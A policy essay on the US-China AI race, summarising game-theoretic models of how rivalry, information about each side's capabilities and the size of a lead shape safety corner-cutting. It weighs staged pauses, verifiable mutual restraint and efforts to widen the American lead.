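At this level of enmity, the leader considers losing as bad as a disaster, so by its own values, overestimating the lead is a worse mistake than underestimating it. A bystander who only wants to avoid a disaster would prefer the overestimate. People who argue about which mistake is worse may be disagreeing about how bad it would be for the other side to win.

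Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. Their formulas give a risk of 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both, because teams that discover they are close cut corners to win. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, open information can be safer than private information.

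This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. Two states choose their safety as before, and the chance that state 1 wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where k is each state's capability minus its safety and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a state that is ahead by a tenth of what full safety costs wins 65 percent of the time, and at m = 20 it wins 88 percent of the time.

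When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they find they are close. In the main example, which has high enmity, if m is above about 6, this open information is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own strength. Below that, it is safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. AI fits that description, since each model improves on the last, but a state would also have to believe a small advantage wins something lasting. Public indexes already rank every new model, so the United States and China are fairly close to the open-information case, at least for released models. If the race is decisive, announcing a tie on weak evidence could do real harm, but that doesn't mean a government should avoid finding out where it stands.

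Stafford and colleagues add time by modeling two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period, the states choose whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits long enough reaches a version that is completely safe.

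They find that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. When enmity is high and the follower still has a decent chance of winning with its inferior technology, it gambles, and it would be more careful if it caught up. When enmity is moderate or the follower is too far behind to win, it waits, and the gap is safer than a tie. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were likewise more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

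Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one low-enmity example, both states always use the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above 17 percent the follower holds back, and above 20 percent the leader does too. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to stop holding back, which would raise the total risk. Time spent on safety helps only if the leader doesn't respond to the improvement by deploying sooner.

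In these models, the states either know each other's capabilities exactly or know only the range of possible capabilities. None of the models includes a leader that is unsure of the gap in the way an American planner is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a possible moratorium on superintelligence, says future work should add each side's uncertainty about how far ahead or behind it is.

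### Rules for spending a lead

A planner who wants to be 90 percent sure of having enough time must plan for less than the median lead. In the illustration with a 20 percent chance of a bad overestimate, and no theft or hidden progress, the plan can take at most about 1.7 months, a quarter of the median lead. If the planner accepts being 80 percent sure, it can take up to 2.9 months. The leader should therefore begin with the safety work that achieves the most in two or three months.

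Planners should use this low figure to decide how much time to count on, but keep their best guess for other purposes. The agencies that leaned towards the worst case on Soviet missiles helped create the mistaken belief in a missile gap. A leader that treats the low figure as the truth may decide that it has no time for safety. Its rival may also misread its response, and *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that hedging that one side considers reasonable can look like aggression to the other.

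Using the lead in stages lets the planner learn how long it is likely to last. Suppose the leader pauses for three months, checks whether the rival has caught up, and only then decides whether to pause for three more. If the rival has not caught up, the chance that the estimate was four times too long falls from 20 percent to 4 percent, because a lead that short would probably have run out already. The chance that the lead lasts another three months is then 63 percent, whereas the chance at the start that it would last the full six months was 50 percent.

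Planning in stages is much less useful if news about the rival arrives late. With a two-month delay, a check at three months shows only that the lead lasted at least one month, and the chance of a bad overestimate falls only to 18 percent. Intelligence about the rival's unreleased models may then be more useful than a better index of the released ones. The work also has to be divided into pieces that are useful on their own, because three months spent on half a safety method may be wasted.

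Before each stage, the leader should write down what evidence would change its estimate. American analysts had evidence of the Bitterfeld calcium in 1947, but interpreted it to fit their existing estimate. It is harder to explain evidence away after agreeing in advance what it would mean. For AI, a leader could decide to shorten its estimate if a Chinese model matched an American one less than three months old on a private hacking test, or if a model trained entirely on Chinese chips came close to the frontier. It should also name evidence for a longer lead, such as Moonshot's major releases slowing to one a year. Otherwise the estimate can move in only one direction, as it did after Sputnik.

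Protecting secrets is worthwhile under almost any assumption about how long the lead will last, and especially for a long plan. A company can keep its weights and methods secret and still tell others how capable its models are. This openness matters because secrecy about capabilities makes restraint harder.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Both face a disaster if the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, they can restrain each other without government intervention. The leader slows or stops until the follower catches up, and the two then advance at the pace of safety research. But if each firm can hide a new model for a while, it can build a lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels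 of risk, restraint survives only if that hidden period is short enough.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same pair, reaches the bleaker conclusion that if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, neither may ever stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, either. If each firm doubts that the other is rational, better monitoring can tempt both to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping themselves.

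In these models the leader gives up its lead in exchange for its rival also holding back. This arrangement works even if the country is not ahead, so it is useful to a country that may have misjudged its lead. The country does need a way to see what the other side is doing. By September 2026, Amodei had called for "pacing the frontier", Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists had asked Washington to support work on the necessary tools.

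In Gan's scenario, a common limit on research lengthens the race from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. A promise by one company would not be enough, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way and the company would get only part of the benefit. The White House accord that six American companies signed on 29 September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.

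Several groups have proposed agreements with China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a joint slowdown that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its plan would give up the American lead, but considers racing the greater risk. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites or who gets the gains afterwards. An agreement is most likely to fail on those questions, and a country that is sure of its lead will find it hardest to compromise on them. Uncertainty may make compromise easier, because a government that doubts its lead expects to give up less.

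Some bargains depend on the size of the gap between leader and follower. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares other discoveries with a follower that agrees to stay away from one dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, this works only for some sizes of gap, so a country that has misjudged its lead could offer the wrong deal. Limits that both sides can check are a better way to prepare when the size of the gap is unknown.

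### The case for widening the lead

A simpler answer to an uncertain lead is to get a longer one, which makes up for a great deal of bad forecasting. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the median is 18 months instead of seven, with the same spread and the same 20 percent chance that the estimate is four times too long, the chance that a six-month plan works rises from 0.50 to 0.85. For a 12-month plan, it rises from 0.11 to 0.64.

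Anthropic argues that a close race also makes companies release models with fewer checks and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It worries about safety at the laboratories that are catching up, because by its count for 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the American lead is large. It thinks such a lead is within reach because Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

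This is a strong case if the United States can lengthen its lead without creating too much danger in the process. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, safety depends on the gap divided by the enmity, so a policy that doubles both leaves the leader no safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile follower may take its greatest risks when it is slipping behind but can still win. A two-year lead might discourage China from gambling, but to reach it the United States would have to pass through shorter leads at which China might be more willing to gamble.

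Widening the lead also takes time, and the present lead may run out first. The new American rules on remote computing will take at least one generation of Chinese models to show their full effect. A leader that counts on an 18-month lead before it has one is making the overestimate that the illustration was meant to prevent.

The two approaches share some of their tools. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the government extend the American lead and also develop ways to verify an agreement and to monitor other countries' computing power without their help. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes the same programme and describes the longer lead as a way to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations. Better security against theft and better tracking of chips would help whether the lead turned out to be three months or 18 months. Harsher measures against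 Chinese companies are riskier, because they help only if the benefit of a longer lead outweighs the harm from increased hostility.
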